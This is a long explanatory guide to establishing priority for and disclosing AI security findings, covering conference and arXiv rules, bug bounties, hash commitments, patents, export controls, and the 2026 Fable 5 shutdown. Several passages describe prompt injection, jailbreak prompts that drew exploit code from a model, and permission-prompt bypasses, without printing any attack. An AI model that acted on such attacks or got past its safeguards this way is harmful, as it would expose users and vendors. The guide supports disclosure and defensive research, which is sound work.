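Conference reviewers have a lot of influence over scientific credit because they can make authors acknowledge earlier work. NeurIPS (2026), one of the largest machine-learning conferences, treats preprints the same as journal papers. Its reviewers can compare a submission with any paper that was online by March 1, 2026. Later papers generally count as "contemporaneous", so reviewers won't reject a submission for comparing poorly with them, though its authors should still cite them. Authors must cite any paper that influenced their submission, whatever its date.

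ICLR, another leading conference, gives preprints less weight. Submissions for its 2026 conference were due by September 24, 2025. Authors didn't have to compare their work with papers that peer-reviewed venues had published on or after July 24, or with papers available only on arXiv, however old. ICLR strongly encourages authors to cite such papers if they know of them, but reviewers can't reject a submission for leaving out the comparison.

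Suppose a researcher posted a preprint about a jailbreak defense in January 2025 and never sent it to a conference. A rival who submitted the same defense to ICLR that September could leave out a comparison with the preprint, but one who submitted it to NeurIPS in 2026 would risk rejection.

ICLR doesn't count an arXiv version of a paper as a previous publication, and NeurIPS wants authors to have "the date-stamp of a public preprint". However, heavily advertising a paper under review may break NeurIPS's anonymity rules. The status of blog posts is less certain. The NeurIPS rule refers to papers, and the senior reviewer handling a submission decides how to date them. A researcher whose best work is on a blog should therefore turn the most important posts into preprints.

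NeurIPS tells authors who expose a security vulnerability to follow the system owner's disclosure procedure, and it can reject work that violates its code of ethics. Someone who publishes a jailbreak early to beat a rival could establish priority but have their conference paper rejected.

For its 2027 conference, ICLR has limited each author to 20 submissions, or to one if the author has never published at a major conference in AI or a related field. A safety researcher who has written influential blog posts for years but never published at such a conference can therefore submit only one paper.

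### arXiv's limit of two papers a month

On October 1, 2026, arXiv began limiting each person to two new submissions per calendar month. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) calls the limit a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation. arXiv received 40,363 submissions in September, about twice as many as two years earlier, and they generated almost 9,000 support requests. The Insider reports that the AI section grew more than sixfold over the same two years.

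arXiv's moderators could already slow down individual authors at their discretion. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, told Gault (2026) that a small share of authors were sending in many poor papers, which could delay good ones by days or weeks. A paper waiting for a moderator isn't public, so somebody else can publish first.

The limit applies only to whoever uploads a paper. Rejected papers count toward it, but papers the author removes before publication don't. Revisions don't count as new submissions, so an author can still correct a mistake. The astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to get around the limit by taking turns. Ten co-authors could upload 20 papers a month between them, while a researcher who works alone can upload two.

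Other recent changes also affect independent researchers more than laboratories. Since January 2026, arXiv has required new authors to get an endorsement from an existing author. Previously, an academic email address was enough. In May, arXiv announced one-year bans for authors who submit unchecked AI text. According to The Insider, moderators look for signs such as references to papers that don't exist.

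Two papers a month is enough for most people, but the limit matters to someone who uses AI to find several unrelated flaws in a few weeks. She can combine any related findings, ask a co-author to upload the third paper, or publish a dated blog post and upload the preprint the next month.

### Who discovered prompt injection?

Several people have a claim to discovering prompt injection. In May 2022, Preamble, a startup in Pittsburgh, found that the attack worked on OpenAI's GPT-3. According to Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022), the company emailed OpenAI on May 3, got a confirmation within 30 minutes and sent more examples the next day. Preamble's *5 Years of Defending AI* says the company kept the method from the public because the attack was so simple and effective.

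In September, Riley Goodside demonstrated the attack in a tweet, and Simon Willison named it in a blog post on September 12. Preamble released its emails on September 22 to establish "an accurate historical record". The company also asks people to cite a preprint about its tests on GPT-3 and three other language models. The reference list in *Knowledge Return Oriented Prompting (KROP)* (2024) dates that preprint to September 5, a week before Willison's post.

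The emails are evidence that Preamble knew of the attack four months before the others wrote about it, but the public could not see them until after Willison's post. The preprint is better evidence of scientific priority because it was public and independently dated. Goodside and Willison made the problem widely known and gave people a name to search for, which is a separate contribution. *Prompt Injection 2.0* (2025) credits Preamble with the founding research, but Preamble's chief executive co-wrote it, so it is weak evidence of what other researchers think.

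Preamble had a good reason to keep quiet and probably lost some of the credit as a result. It could have protected its claim by publishing a hash commitment in May, which would have proved the date of its report without revealing the attack.

### When several people report the same vulnerability

In a bug bounty, when the vendor receives a report matters more than when anything is published. Anthropic's security bounty pays only for the first report of a vulnerability, and only if the company can fully reproduce the problem from it. Several vulnerabilities with one underlying cause earn one payment. If the company announces the flaw, it will name the finder with the finder's permission.

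Suppose one finder sends Anthropic a plausible AI-written description of a flaw at 9 a.m., with no working demonstration, and another sends a working attack on the same flaw at 3 p.m. The second finder should get the money. Anthropic may also close AI-written reports that are false or theoretical, so forwarding a model's unchecked output is a poor way to secure priority.

A finder whose report is closed as a duplicate usually can't see the earlier report and has to trust the vendor that it exists. Sometimes no earlier report exists. Anthropic, for example, warns that it will probably close reports of permission-prompt bypasses in Claude Code, its coding tool, as duplicates if a repair project already under way will fix them. This may be fair, since the company already knows about the general problem, but an outsider can't check whether the project covers a particular flaw. Vendors could reduce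 suspicion by telling the later finder when they first learned of the flaw and publishing evidence of that date after the fix.

A CVE number identifies a vulnerability, so ten people who find the same bug should share one number. The record can credit the finder, the reporter, the coordinator and the person who wrote the fix under separate labels. Another label, for tools, lets the record mention an AI model without presenting the model as the finder. The organization that assigns the number, often the vendor itself, writes the record and doesn't have to credit anyone. Finders should ask about credit before the advisory comes out and say how they want their names to appear.

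Now that AI has made duplicate reports more common, vendors should name everyone who independently reported a bug before the fix. This costs them almost nothing. Paying everyone in full is harder to justify, because a finder could share the bug with friends and have each of them claim the reward.

### How a hash commitment works

A hash function turns a document of any length into a short code. The same document always produces the same code, and changing one comma produces a completely different one. With a modern function such as SHA-3, nobody knows a practical way to recover an unpredictable document from its code, or to find two documents with the same code. A finder can use this to prove that she had a report on a certain date:

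1. She writes the report, including her name, and saves the exact file, *D*.
2. Her computer generates a long random string, *r*, which she keeps secret.
3. She joins the two and calculates the code, C = H(D + r), where H is the hash function.
4. She publishes C somewhere with an independent date, such as a public mailing list.
5. When the embargo ends, she publishes *D* and *r*. Anyone can repeat the calculation and check that the result is C.

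The random string stops people from guessing the report. Suppose she leaves it out and commits to a single sentence saying which product leaks which data by which route. With 1,000 likely products, 100 kinds of data and 100 routes, there are 10 million possible sentences. A computer that calculates 10 million hashes per second could test them all in about a second, and the matching sentence would reveal the flaw.

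A random 128-bit string has 2^128 possible values, or about 3.4 × 10^38. Even if an attacker guessed the sentence correctly, the same computer would need about 10^24 years to try every string with it. The finder must keep a copy of the string safe, because without it she can't prove anything either.

A matching code proves that the file existed by the time the finder published the code. The report could still be wrong or copied, and someone else may have found the flaw earlier without disclosing it. A dishonest person could also commit to many contradictory claims and reveal only the one that turned out to be true. Readers should therefore ask how many commitments a finder has made but never revealed.

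Bounty rules can also limit what a finder may say about a commitment. Anthropic's rule about waiting for written notice covers even the existence of a vulnerability, so publishing a code with the caption "vulnerability in Claude Code" before then would break it. Without a caption, the code reveals almost nothing, but a careful participant would still ask first.

### Anthropic's hashes for unpatched bugs

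When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, more than 99% of the vulnerabilities the model had found were still unpatched. Anthropic couldn't safely describe them, which made its claims hard to check. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) therefore included 15 hashes of reports and attack programs covering web browsers, operating systems, cryptography libraries and other software.

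They promised to replace each hash with the document within 135 days of reporting the vulnerability to whoever could fix it. In its main announcement, Anthropic promised the details only "after a fix is in place". The 135-day limit is important because, under that promise alone, a slow vendor could have postponed the check indefinitely.

Carlini and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the hashes prove nothing about the contents of the files, which "could be empty". They rely on how hard it is to work backward from a hash to the document. Readers also need to know that Anthropic couldn't have prepared two documents with the same hash and chosen between them later. Finding such a pair for the version of SHA-3 they used would take around 2^112 attempts, far more than any computer can make.

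Anthropic's public ledger now covers many more findings and uses a longer hash. Each hash covers a file in a fixed format, because a single extra space would change the hash. Until Anthropic reports a finding to the maintainer, the ledger shows only the hash and its date. The severity rating appears after that. Once the disclosure period ends, readers can download the original file and check it against the hash.

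Anthropic never removes a hash from the ledger, even when it withdraws the finding, so readers can count failed claims as well as successful ones. The hashed file includes the severity ratings at the time. If an outside firm later changes its rating, the ledger shows both. If Anthropic takes down a finding after publishing it, the company withholds the original file, so readers can no longer check its hash.

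Anthropic doesn't list a random string among the contents of these files, and Carlini and colleagues don't mention one for the April hashes. The risk is much smaller than in the one-sentence example, because an attacker would have to guess the exact wording of a long technical description, along with the times, the location of the bug and a hash of the attack program. But Anthropic leaves a field blank if it doesn't have the information, and a file with many blank fields would be easier to guess. Adding a random string would remove that risk with very little effort.

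The April post is also on Anthropic's own website, and the company edited it two days later to update the author list. That edit was harmless, but anyone who wants to rely on the date of the hashes should use a copy that someone else archived.

### What a patent can cover

Unlike a hash commitment, a patent gives its owner the right to stop other people from using an invention in the country or region that granted the patent, usually until 20 years after the application. A flaw is rarely patentable because finding it is a discovery about something that already exists, but a method of testing for the flaw or defending against it may qualify if it is new and not obvious.

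Software is harder to patent. In *Alice Corp. v. CLS Bank* (2014), the US Supreme Court ruled that running an abstract idea on a computer doesn't make it patentable. The European Patent Convention excludes discoveries, mathematical methods and computer programs "as such", so an applicant has to show that the defense solves a technical problem in a technical way. An AI model can't be named as the inventor in either system. If a model suggested the defense, the applicant should keep a record of what people contributed.

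Preamble patented a defense against prompt injection that separates trusted instructions from untrusted text, so that a model doesn't obey commands hidden in a user's data. It filed a provisional application in May 2022, the same month it wrote to OpenAI. In the US, a provisional application holds a filing date for 12 months without examination. Preamble (2024) announced the resulting patent in October 2024. Its press release describes exclusive rights to mitigate prompt injection in AI models that accept text. But a patent covers only what its claims describe, and other defenses may fall outside them.

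One reasonable objection to patenting safety measures is that developers may avoid a good defense if they have to pay for it or risk a lawsuit. A startup might answer that it couldn't have afforded the research without the prospect of a patent. The owner can reduce the conflict by promising not to enforce the patent against people who use the defense only to protect their own systems.

A private bug report can also endanger a patent. The European Patent Office treats information as public if even one person could obtain it without a duty to keep it confidential. Before suggesting a patentable defense to a vendor, a finder should file a patent application or get the vendor to agree to keep the defense confidential. Participants in Anthropic's bounty program give the company full rights to use their reports to address vulnerabilities, including by sharing details with third parties.

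### An inventor's own publication in five patent systems

To be patentable, an invention must be new compared with the prior art, which normally includes everything the inventor has already published about it. Some countries give inventors a grace period after publishing in which to file a patent application.

| Where | Law | Grace period for the inventor's own blog post | What the applicant must do |
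|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 35 U.S.C. § 102 | One year | Usually nothing at filing, but the examiner may ask for proof |
| European Patent Convention (about 40 countries, including the UK) | Articles 54 and 55 | None | Nothing can restore the right |
| Japan | Patent Act, Article 30 | One year | Claim the exception when filing, and send proof within 30 days |
| South Korea | Patent Act, Article 30 | 12 months | The same, though an applicant can pay to add a missing claim later |
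| China | Patent Law, Article 24 | None | Nothing can restore the right |

Europe and China have six-month exceptions, but for other situations. Europe's covers disclosures resulting from an evident abuse of the inventor's rights, such as a breach of confidence, and display at certain official international exhibitions. China's covers leaks without the inventor's consent, recognized exhibitions, certain academic or technical meetings, and disclosure in the public interest during a national emergency. A talk at an ordinary machine-learning conference may not qualify for China's exception, which covers only meetings that particular official or national bodies organize or recognize.

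### A defense posted on March 1, 2026

Suppose an engineer invents a defense that checks each action an AI agent is about to take against the user's request and blocks those that don't fit. She describes it fully on her blog on March 1, 2026, without having filed a patent application anywhere.

She immediately loses the right to patent the defense in Europe and China. She can still apply in the United States, Japan and South Korea until March 1, 2027, about 12 weeks from early December 2026. March 1 is a public holiday in South Korea, so filing there by Friday, February 26 would be safer.

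A researcher who has described her invention in a blog post could easily lose the chance to patent it in Japan and South Korea by mistake. Under the Paris Convention, an inventor who files in one country normally has 12 months to file in others and keep the first date. But the grace periods in Japan and South Korea apply only if she files there, or files an international application that covers them, within a year of the publication, regardless of when she first filed elsewhere. If she files only in the United States in February 2027 and applies in Tokyo in June, her blog post will count as prior art against her Japanese application. One international application under the Patent Cooperation Treaty, filed by March 1, 2027, can keep the post from counting against her in all three countries.

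Waiting until the last day is risky even if she gets the dates right, because another team might have independently published the same defense in July 2026. In the United States, her earlier post protects her from later publications of the same material, although anything the other team added can still count as prior art. Japan and South Korea excuse only publications that come from her, so the July paper could defeat her applications there.

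In Europe and China, she may still be able to patent something the blog post left out. For example, if she worked out a much faster version in April and told nobody, she could apply for a patent on that version. It would have to be new and not obvious to a specialist who had read the original post.

She could have avoided most of these problems by filing a US provisional application the day before she published. She would then have had 12 months to apply in all five systems and claim that filing date. The provisional application would have needed to describe the defense at least as fully as the blog did, because an applicant can't claim its date for details it leaves out.

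### Publishing to stop other people's patents

Many researchers only want to stop others from patenting their idea, and publishing it can be enough. From March 1, 2026, the engineer's post is prior art in all five systems against later applications for the same defense. A rival in the United States might get around it by proving that they published the defense first and filed within a year of doing so.

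Publishing a defense to keep others from patenting it, called defensive publication, works only if the post explains the defense well enough for a specialist to build it, the date can be proved, and a patent examiner finds the post. Examiners are more likely to search preprints and technical databases than personal blogs, so a researcher who posts on a blog should also put a copy in one of those.

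Withholding details from a post weakens its protection against later patents, because it blocks patents only on what it discloses or makes obvious. Publishing a hash of a document blocks no patents until the finder reveals the document itself. The document then becomes prior art from the day she reveals it, not the day she published the hash.

The engineer's post also can't stop a patent that someone applied for before March 1, 2026. Patent offices usually keep applications secret for 18 months, so she might not see one from February 2026 until August 2027. Publishing the defense also doesn't give her permission to use it if an older patent covers part of it. For instance, if her product also separates trusted from untrusted text, she should check the claims of Preamble's patent before selling the product.

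## Making a finding accessible and accepted in other countries

The engineer's blog post is prior art in China from the day it goes online, even if hardly anyone there can open the page. But using a finding abroad also requires that another researcher can access it, understand it and repeat the test, and that a regulator is willing to rely on it.

### Language, blocked sites and models that aren't for sale

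China blocks many foreign websites, including X, Google's Blogger service and Hugging Face. Someone who uses one of these to warn about a Chinese open-weight model may not reach the model's developers or most of its users. Also posting the warning on a preprint server or a plain website makes it more likely to reach them.

Translation software has made foreign-language posts much easier to read, but readers still have to find them. A security team in Seoul that searches in Korean for a product's Korean name may never see an English post about it, and few people outside China search Chinese databases.

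Readers may also be unable to repeat the test. OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their models in China, and since September 2025 Anthropic has also excluded companies elsewhere that are majority-owned by Chinese firms. A researcher in Shanghai can read a jailbreak study of Claude but has no authorized way to check it. American researchers can download DeepSeek's open-weight models and repeat tests on them.

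### Who could use Claude Mythos, and when

Access to a model can change quickly even in friendly countries, as it did with Anthropic's Mythos models. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it chose 12 American technology companies as its main partners and gave access to about 40 other organizations, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*. The UK's AI Security Institute tested the model that month. Politico contacted eight national cybersecurity agencies in Europe, and only Germany's confirmed that it was talking to Anthropic about the model, which it hadn't been able to test.

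| Date in 2026 | Who had access |
|---|---|
| April | About 50 organizations, mostly American, and the UK's AI Security Institute |
| June 2–3 | About 150 more organizations in over 15 countries, including Japan's government and South Korea's internet security agency |
| June 12 | Nobody outside Anthropic could use Mythos 5, the new version, after a US export order |
| June 26 | The US government let selected American organizations use Mythos 5 again |
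| September 10 | The EU confirmed that its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had Mythos 5 |

Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced the June expansion without naming the countries. According to Hindustan Times' *India joins global cyber elite as Anthropic expands ultra-powerful ‘Mythos’ AI*, the Financial Times listed them as Canada, Australia, New Zealand, India, Japan, South Korea and eight European countries, including France and Germany. The new members reportedly included NATO, ENISA and two companies that run much of the world's financial infrastructure, Swift and Euroclear.

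South Korea's science ministry confirmed on June 3 that the Korea Internet & Security Agency and major Korean companies had gained access to Anthropic's Mythos model. The companies reportedly include Samsung Electronics, SK Hynix and SK Telecom, according to The Straits Times' *South Korea secures access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI model, Science Ministry says*. Japan announced access for its government and some banks on the same day, according to Japan Today's *Gov't, banks given access to latest Anthropic AI model for security*. Japan's finance minister had first learned of the upcoming access from US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which suggests that Anthropic wasn't deciding alone.

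ENISA waited much longer for access to Mythos. In late May, Anthropic proposed giving it access, but the two sides spent months negotiating what kind, and the US export order complicated the talks. Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) reports that ENISA got Mythos 5 but not the newer Mythos 5.1. When it got access, the agency had been on a published list of participants for three months.

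Britain's access also shrank when its institute didn't get Mythos 5.1 before release, although it had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* quotes the campaigner Ed Newton-Rex, who said an institute that relies on companies to volunteer their models "has no teeth". The article also says this may have been a single decision rather than a policy, and the institute did test Mythos 5.2 before its release in November. Newton-Rex's complaint still applies because the institute could not require Anthropic to provide either model.

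Anthropic now offers Mythos 5.2 to vetted cyberdefenders and life scientists, who apply through the programs described on its *Claude Mythos 5.2* page. An independent researcher who only wants to check Anthropic's published results doesn't fit very well into either group.

How much access to the model matters depends on the finding. If Mythos discovers a bug in a mail server, a maintainer in Osaka can confirm it by running the proof of concept on the server, without using Mythos. Anthropic has also said that Mythos writes a working attack on the first attempt in more than 83% of cases, but nobody can check that figure without the model. Testers can't use Fable 5 instead, because its safeguards block the tasks they would need to run.

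### Glasswing's confidentiality rules

Project Glasswing partners were at first supposed to keep their findings inside the program. Anthropic said the partners had asked for this because they worried about exposing sensitive findings and thought attackers might target any company known to be taking part.

Those are sound reasons for hiding an unpatched bug in a partner's own software, but they are much weaker when a bank finds a flaw in a program that thousands of other banks use. Under the original rules, the people who could have warned those banks had agreed not to do so.

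In May, Anthropic let Project Glasswing partners share findings, tools, code and advice outside the program. The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme* lists who they can share with: security teams at other companies, industry bodies, regulators, open-source maintainers, the press and the public. Partners must still allow reasonable time for patching and leave out details that would help attackers.

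Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, had written to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that no organization should be "contractually restricted from warning others" about urgent cyber risks. His letter probably didn't cause the change by itself. Quartz reports that Anthropic had begun telling partners about the new terms the week before he sent it. Other lawmakers and critics had already argued that the secrecy put smaller organizations at a disadvantage.

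The new rules permit sharing but don't require it. American banks with access have passed findings to community and regional banks without it, and UK banks could do the same. A small hospital in a country with no Glasswing member still depends on someone choosing to share findings with it.

### How publication changes what an American may send abroad

US export rules treat a public web page very differently from a private email with the same contents. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover "dual-use" goods, software and technical information, which have both civilian and military uses. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, an exporter's first step is to work out whether the item or activity is subject to the rules.

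eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published* excludes unclassified technology or software from US export regulations once it is available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". This condition can be met by posting it on a website anyone can visit, putting it in a public library, presenting it at an open conference or selling it by subscription to anyone who wants it.

The rule also lets an author send a draft to foreign co-authors, journal reviewers, conference organizers or researchers doing fundamental research, if the author intends the information to become public once the draft is accepted.

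Suppose an American researcher has written a paper about a way to extract data from AI agents:

| What she sends abroad | Does the rule treat it as published? |
|---|---|
| A link to the paper on an open website | Yes |
| The draft, to a co-author in Seoul, for an open conference | Yes, if she intends to publish what it contains |
| The draft, to a foreign company that must keep it secret | Probably not |
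| Attack prompts that she left out of the public paper | No |

The last row affects anyone who publishes a summary and reserves the details for vetted people. Only the published summary is exempt from the export regulations, so they have to check whether the regulations restrict sending the withheld prompts to a vetted tester in another country, or showing them to a foreign citizen in their own office, which can count as a "deemed" export.

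Most ordinary technical information can go to most countries without an export license, and the special controls on technology for intrusion software exempt vulnerability disclosure. That exemption covers disclosure to people responsible for fixing a flaw or coordinating the repair, so it would cover a report to a foreign vendor more clearly than a demonstration for an interested friend.

The regulations still apply to two kinds of published material: some encryption software, unless its source code meets further conditions, and files ready to load into a machine that makes guns. A cryptographer should therefore check how the regulations classify code that attacks a cipher before posting it. Publishing the code also doesn't exempt her from other laws or from a confidentiality agreement she has signed.

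### The nineteen-day shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on June 9, 2026, and Mythos 5 to a small group of partners. On June 12, it received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary. Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* quotes the order, which required a license before Anthropic could provide either model "to any destination worldwide or to any ‘foreign person’ wherever located". The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. In the letter, Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but didn't explain why the order was necessary.

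Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. On June 26, the government allowed some American organizations to use Mythos 5 again. Fatimah (2026) reports in *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* that these included more than 100 companies and institutions. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after the order. According to Techzine, Mythos 5 remained limited to approved American organizations.

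The cause was a report from researchers at Amazon, who had found prompts that made Fable 5 identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code that showed how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that every other model the company tried could produce the same exploit code, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. In *‘It’s not a jailbreak’*, Ma (2026) reports that a cybersecurity chief executive also disputed the government's reading of the research and said the work was for defense.

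Anthropic had a large financial stake in this argument, but it named eight models that it said could reproduce the exploit, a claim others can test. The government published no analysis of its own. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), officials had by then described their evidence to the company only orally.

Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. It also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, which is a minor inconvenience for Fable's users.

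The legal basis for the order was new. In Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, the law firm Mayer Brown notes that the Commerce Department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely isn't an export if the customer never receives the underlying technology. Companies have relied on that advice since, and Congress has been considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which would be unnecessary if the department already had that power. One of Anthropic's customers, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order.

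During the shutdown, the rule on published information let a researcher in Toronto read anything published about Fable 5, but because of the order they couldn't run a single prompt to check it. The same could happen with any closed American model at a few hours' notice. Anyone studying one should save complete logs as they go, since these may be the only evidence left if the model becomes unavailable. Downloaded copies of an open-weight model would keep working.

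### CVE, EUVD and the Chinese databases

A vulnerability found in one country may also be hard to look up in another, because governments keep separate lists.

| | CVE | EU Vulnerability Database | China's CNNVD and CNVD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who assigns the number | Several hundred approved companies, governments and research bodies | ENISA | A state security-testing center (CNNVD) and the national response team (CNVD) |
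| Where most entries come from | Vendors and finders | CVE and other existing sources | Chinese reports, vendors and foreign databases |
| Link to the other lists | Mainly through references to advisories | Lists the CVE number beside its own | Usually gives the CVE number if there is one |
| Main language | English | English | Chinese |

The CVE number links these lists. Several Chinese companies, including Huawei, can assign one, so a flaw in their products can have the same number everywhere. The weakness is that the CVE program depends on US government funding. In April 2025, its contract with MITRE came within a day of expiring. ENISA launched the European database the following month. It had started work much earlier, because the NIS2 Directive requires such a database, but the near-expiry showed why a second list is useful.

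Europe still depends on CVE because the European database takes so much of its content from there. If CVE stopped, ENISA could keep numbering vulnerabilities, but it would have to find or write many of the descriptions itself.

Differences between vulnerability databases do the most harm when an entry has no CVE number. Companies generally use software to check the programs they run against a list of CVEs, and that software won't report a flaw that appears only in a Chinese database. China's restrictions on sending unpublished details abroad may also have kept foreign coordinators from hearing about the flaw earlier. When two databases list the same flaw under different numbers, people may count it twice, or see a correction to one entry but miss a correction to the other.

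The lists can also disagree about dates. In 2018 the security company Recorded Future reported that CNNVD had changed the original publication dates of more than 260 vulnerabilities after the company pointed out how late they were published. CNNVD belongs to a body with ties to the Ministry of State Security, so the delays raised suspicion that intelligence officers were seeing the flaws first. Recorded Future could show the change because it had kept copies of the earlier entries.

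Jailbreaks rarely get a CVE number, so the European database usually has no entry to import. AVID and the AI Incident Database can record some of them, but neither has an official role in any country.

### Can a regulator act on a blog post?

The EU can open an investigation because of a blog post, but it doesn't have to. Under Article 90 of the AI Act, a panel of independent scientists may send the AI Office a "qualified alert". The panel must have reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that it should be classified as a model with systemic risk.

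For a researcher with evidence of such a risk, the process would run like this:

1. She publishes the finding and sends it to the panel or the AI Office.
2. The panel decides whether to issue an alert. The alert must set out the facts and the panel's reasons, and can include information the panel has gathered for itself.
3. The AI Office informs the board that represents the member states. It can then demand documents from the developer, test the model or appoint experts to test it.
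4. If the tests support a serious concern about systemic risk, the European Commission can require the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

Article 90 of the EU AI Act doesn't require peer review. The scientific panel, rather than the researcher, is responsible for the argument in an alert, so its members will want enough detail to defend it. The researcher has no right to an alert or an answer. A company that builds products on the model has a slightly stronger position because Article 89 lets it file a formal complaint that the developer has broken the rules.

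The EU is also working out whose tests should count when a developer relies on outside evaluators. At a workshop in July 2026, the AI Office showed a proposed scoring system to experts from 19 organizations. Evaluators would need to know the subject, such as biology, be skilled at testing models, and be free from the developer's "managerial, financial or operational influence". The European Commission published its account of the workshop in October and said the office's views could still change.

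A good score would presumably help a foreign evaluator's report be taken seriously in Brussels. Influence that involves no money will be difficult to score. METR's admission about its OpenAI report, for example, concerned future access, not payment. A score based only on ownership and income would miss that, but a system that disqualified every evaluator hoping for future access would leave hardly anyone to do the work.

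These scores apply to the evaluators that developers use to meet their legal duties. The AI Office can still read a careful preprint by someone with no score. Using the scores to exclude such work would be a mistake, because independent researchers often find what the official testers missed.

The American order of June 12 was based on a private finding that no journal had reviewed. The government acted within three days of Fable 5's public release. No panel had to give reasons, and there was no agreed scale for how serious a jailbreak was. Speed is valuable if a model really is helping people attack power stations. But on Anthropic's account, a comparison with a few older models would have shown that Fable 5 added nothing, and the government could have asked for one before it cut off every user. The European procedure would probably have avoided that mistake, but it might take weeks in an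 emergency.

South Korea's response to DeepSeek is a better model for using a public finding. In early 2025, journalists and security researchers reported that DeepSeek's app was sending users' data to other companies. South Korea's privacy regulator ran its own tests on the app, confirmed some of the problems, and announced in February that DeepSeek had suspended new downloads in the country. In April it concluded that the app had sent personal data abroad, including what users typed, without proper consent. Downloads resumed after DeepSeek made changes. The regulator used the public reports to decide what to investigate, but based its decision on evidence from its own tests.

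Regulators can act on less evidence when they are only giving advice. On May 22, 2026, Japan's Financial Services Agency urged banks to prepare for AI-assisted attacks, and even to consider suspending some systems. The Straits Times' *Japan government to get access to Anthropic’s latest AI* reports that the Japanese government was still waiting for access to Mythos that day, so the agency must have relied on what others had said about such models. That was reasonable, because a bank that prepares for an attack that never comes loses far less than a company whose product the government shuts down.

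### Preparing a finding for readers abroad

The London researcher plans to publish her finding on February 3 that a jailbreak works on three developers' models, but she will not include the prompts. A little preparation would make her warning more useful outside Britain.

A researcher should publish a finding on her blog, on a preprint server and in an archive that issues a permanent identifier, such as Zenodo. A regulator may open her link two years later, and web pages often disappear. The Pew Research Center found in 2024 that 38% of pages that had existed in 2013 were gone a decade later. An archived copy also gives readers another way to reach the finding if one of the other sites is blocked. None of the copies should require a login or carry a notice against sharing, because any American co-authors may need to rely on the US export rule for published information.

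Each version needs a number, a date and a line about what changed. If OpenAI fixes the jailbreak in March, she should note the fix in a new version and keep the old one online, so that someone in Seoul who cited the February text can still find it. The altered dates at CNNVD are a good reason to save copies of other people's pages too, particularly any advisory she relies on.

Translating the whole report is seldom worth the effort, but a one-page summary in Chinese, Japanese and Korean would help people find it. English is enough for the AI Office. A language model can write the first draft of each translation. A fluent speaker who knows the subject should then check the product names, the numbers and every "may" or "can", because changing "may reveal files" to "reveals files" could cause panic or an expensive legal dispute. If nobody is available to check, the researcher should label the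 translation as automatic and state that the English version prevails.

She should also attach a machine-readable record, which FLARE-AI can generate from her report. The record should include the details she sent the developers and any identifiers the flaw has in other databases. Machine-readable records already let the European database copy well-formed CVE entries without anyone at ENISA retyping them. No similar system yet moves jailbreak reports between countries automatically, so for now the main benefit is that a foreign analyst can match her report with others without guessing which "GPT" or "Gemini" she meant.

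Finally, she can help people who aren't allowed to use the models. Full logs, with the dangerous parts removed, would let a researcher in Shanghai check her arithmetic and scoring, though not whether the models gave those answers. If the jailbreak also works on an open-weight model, she should report that result separately, because it's the one that vetted testers in almost any country could repeat, once she has checked that she may send them the prompts.
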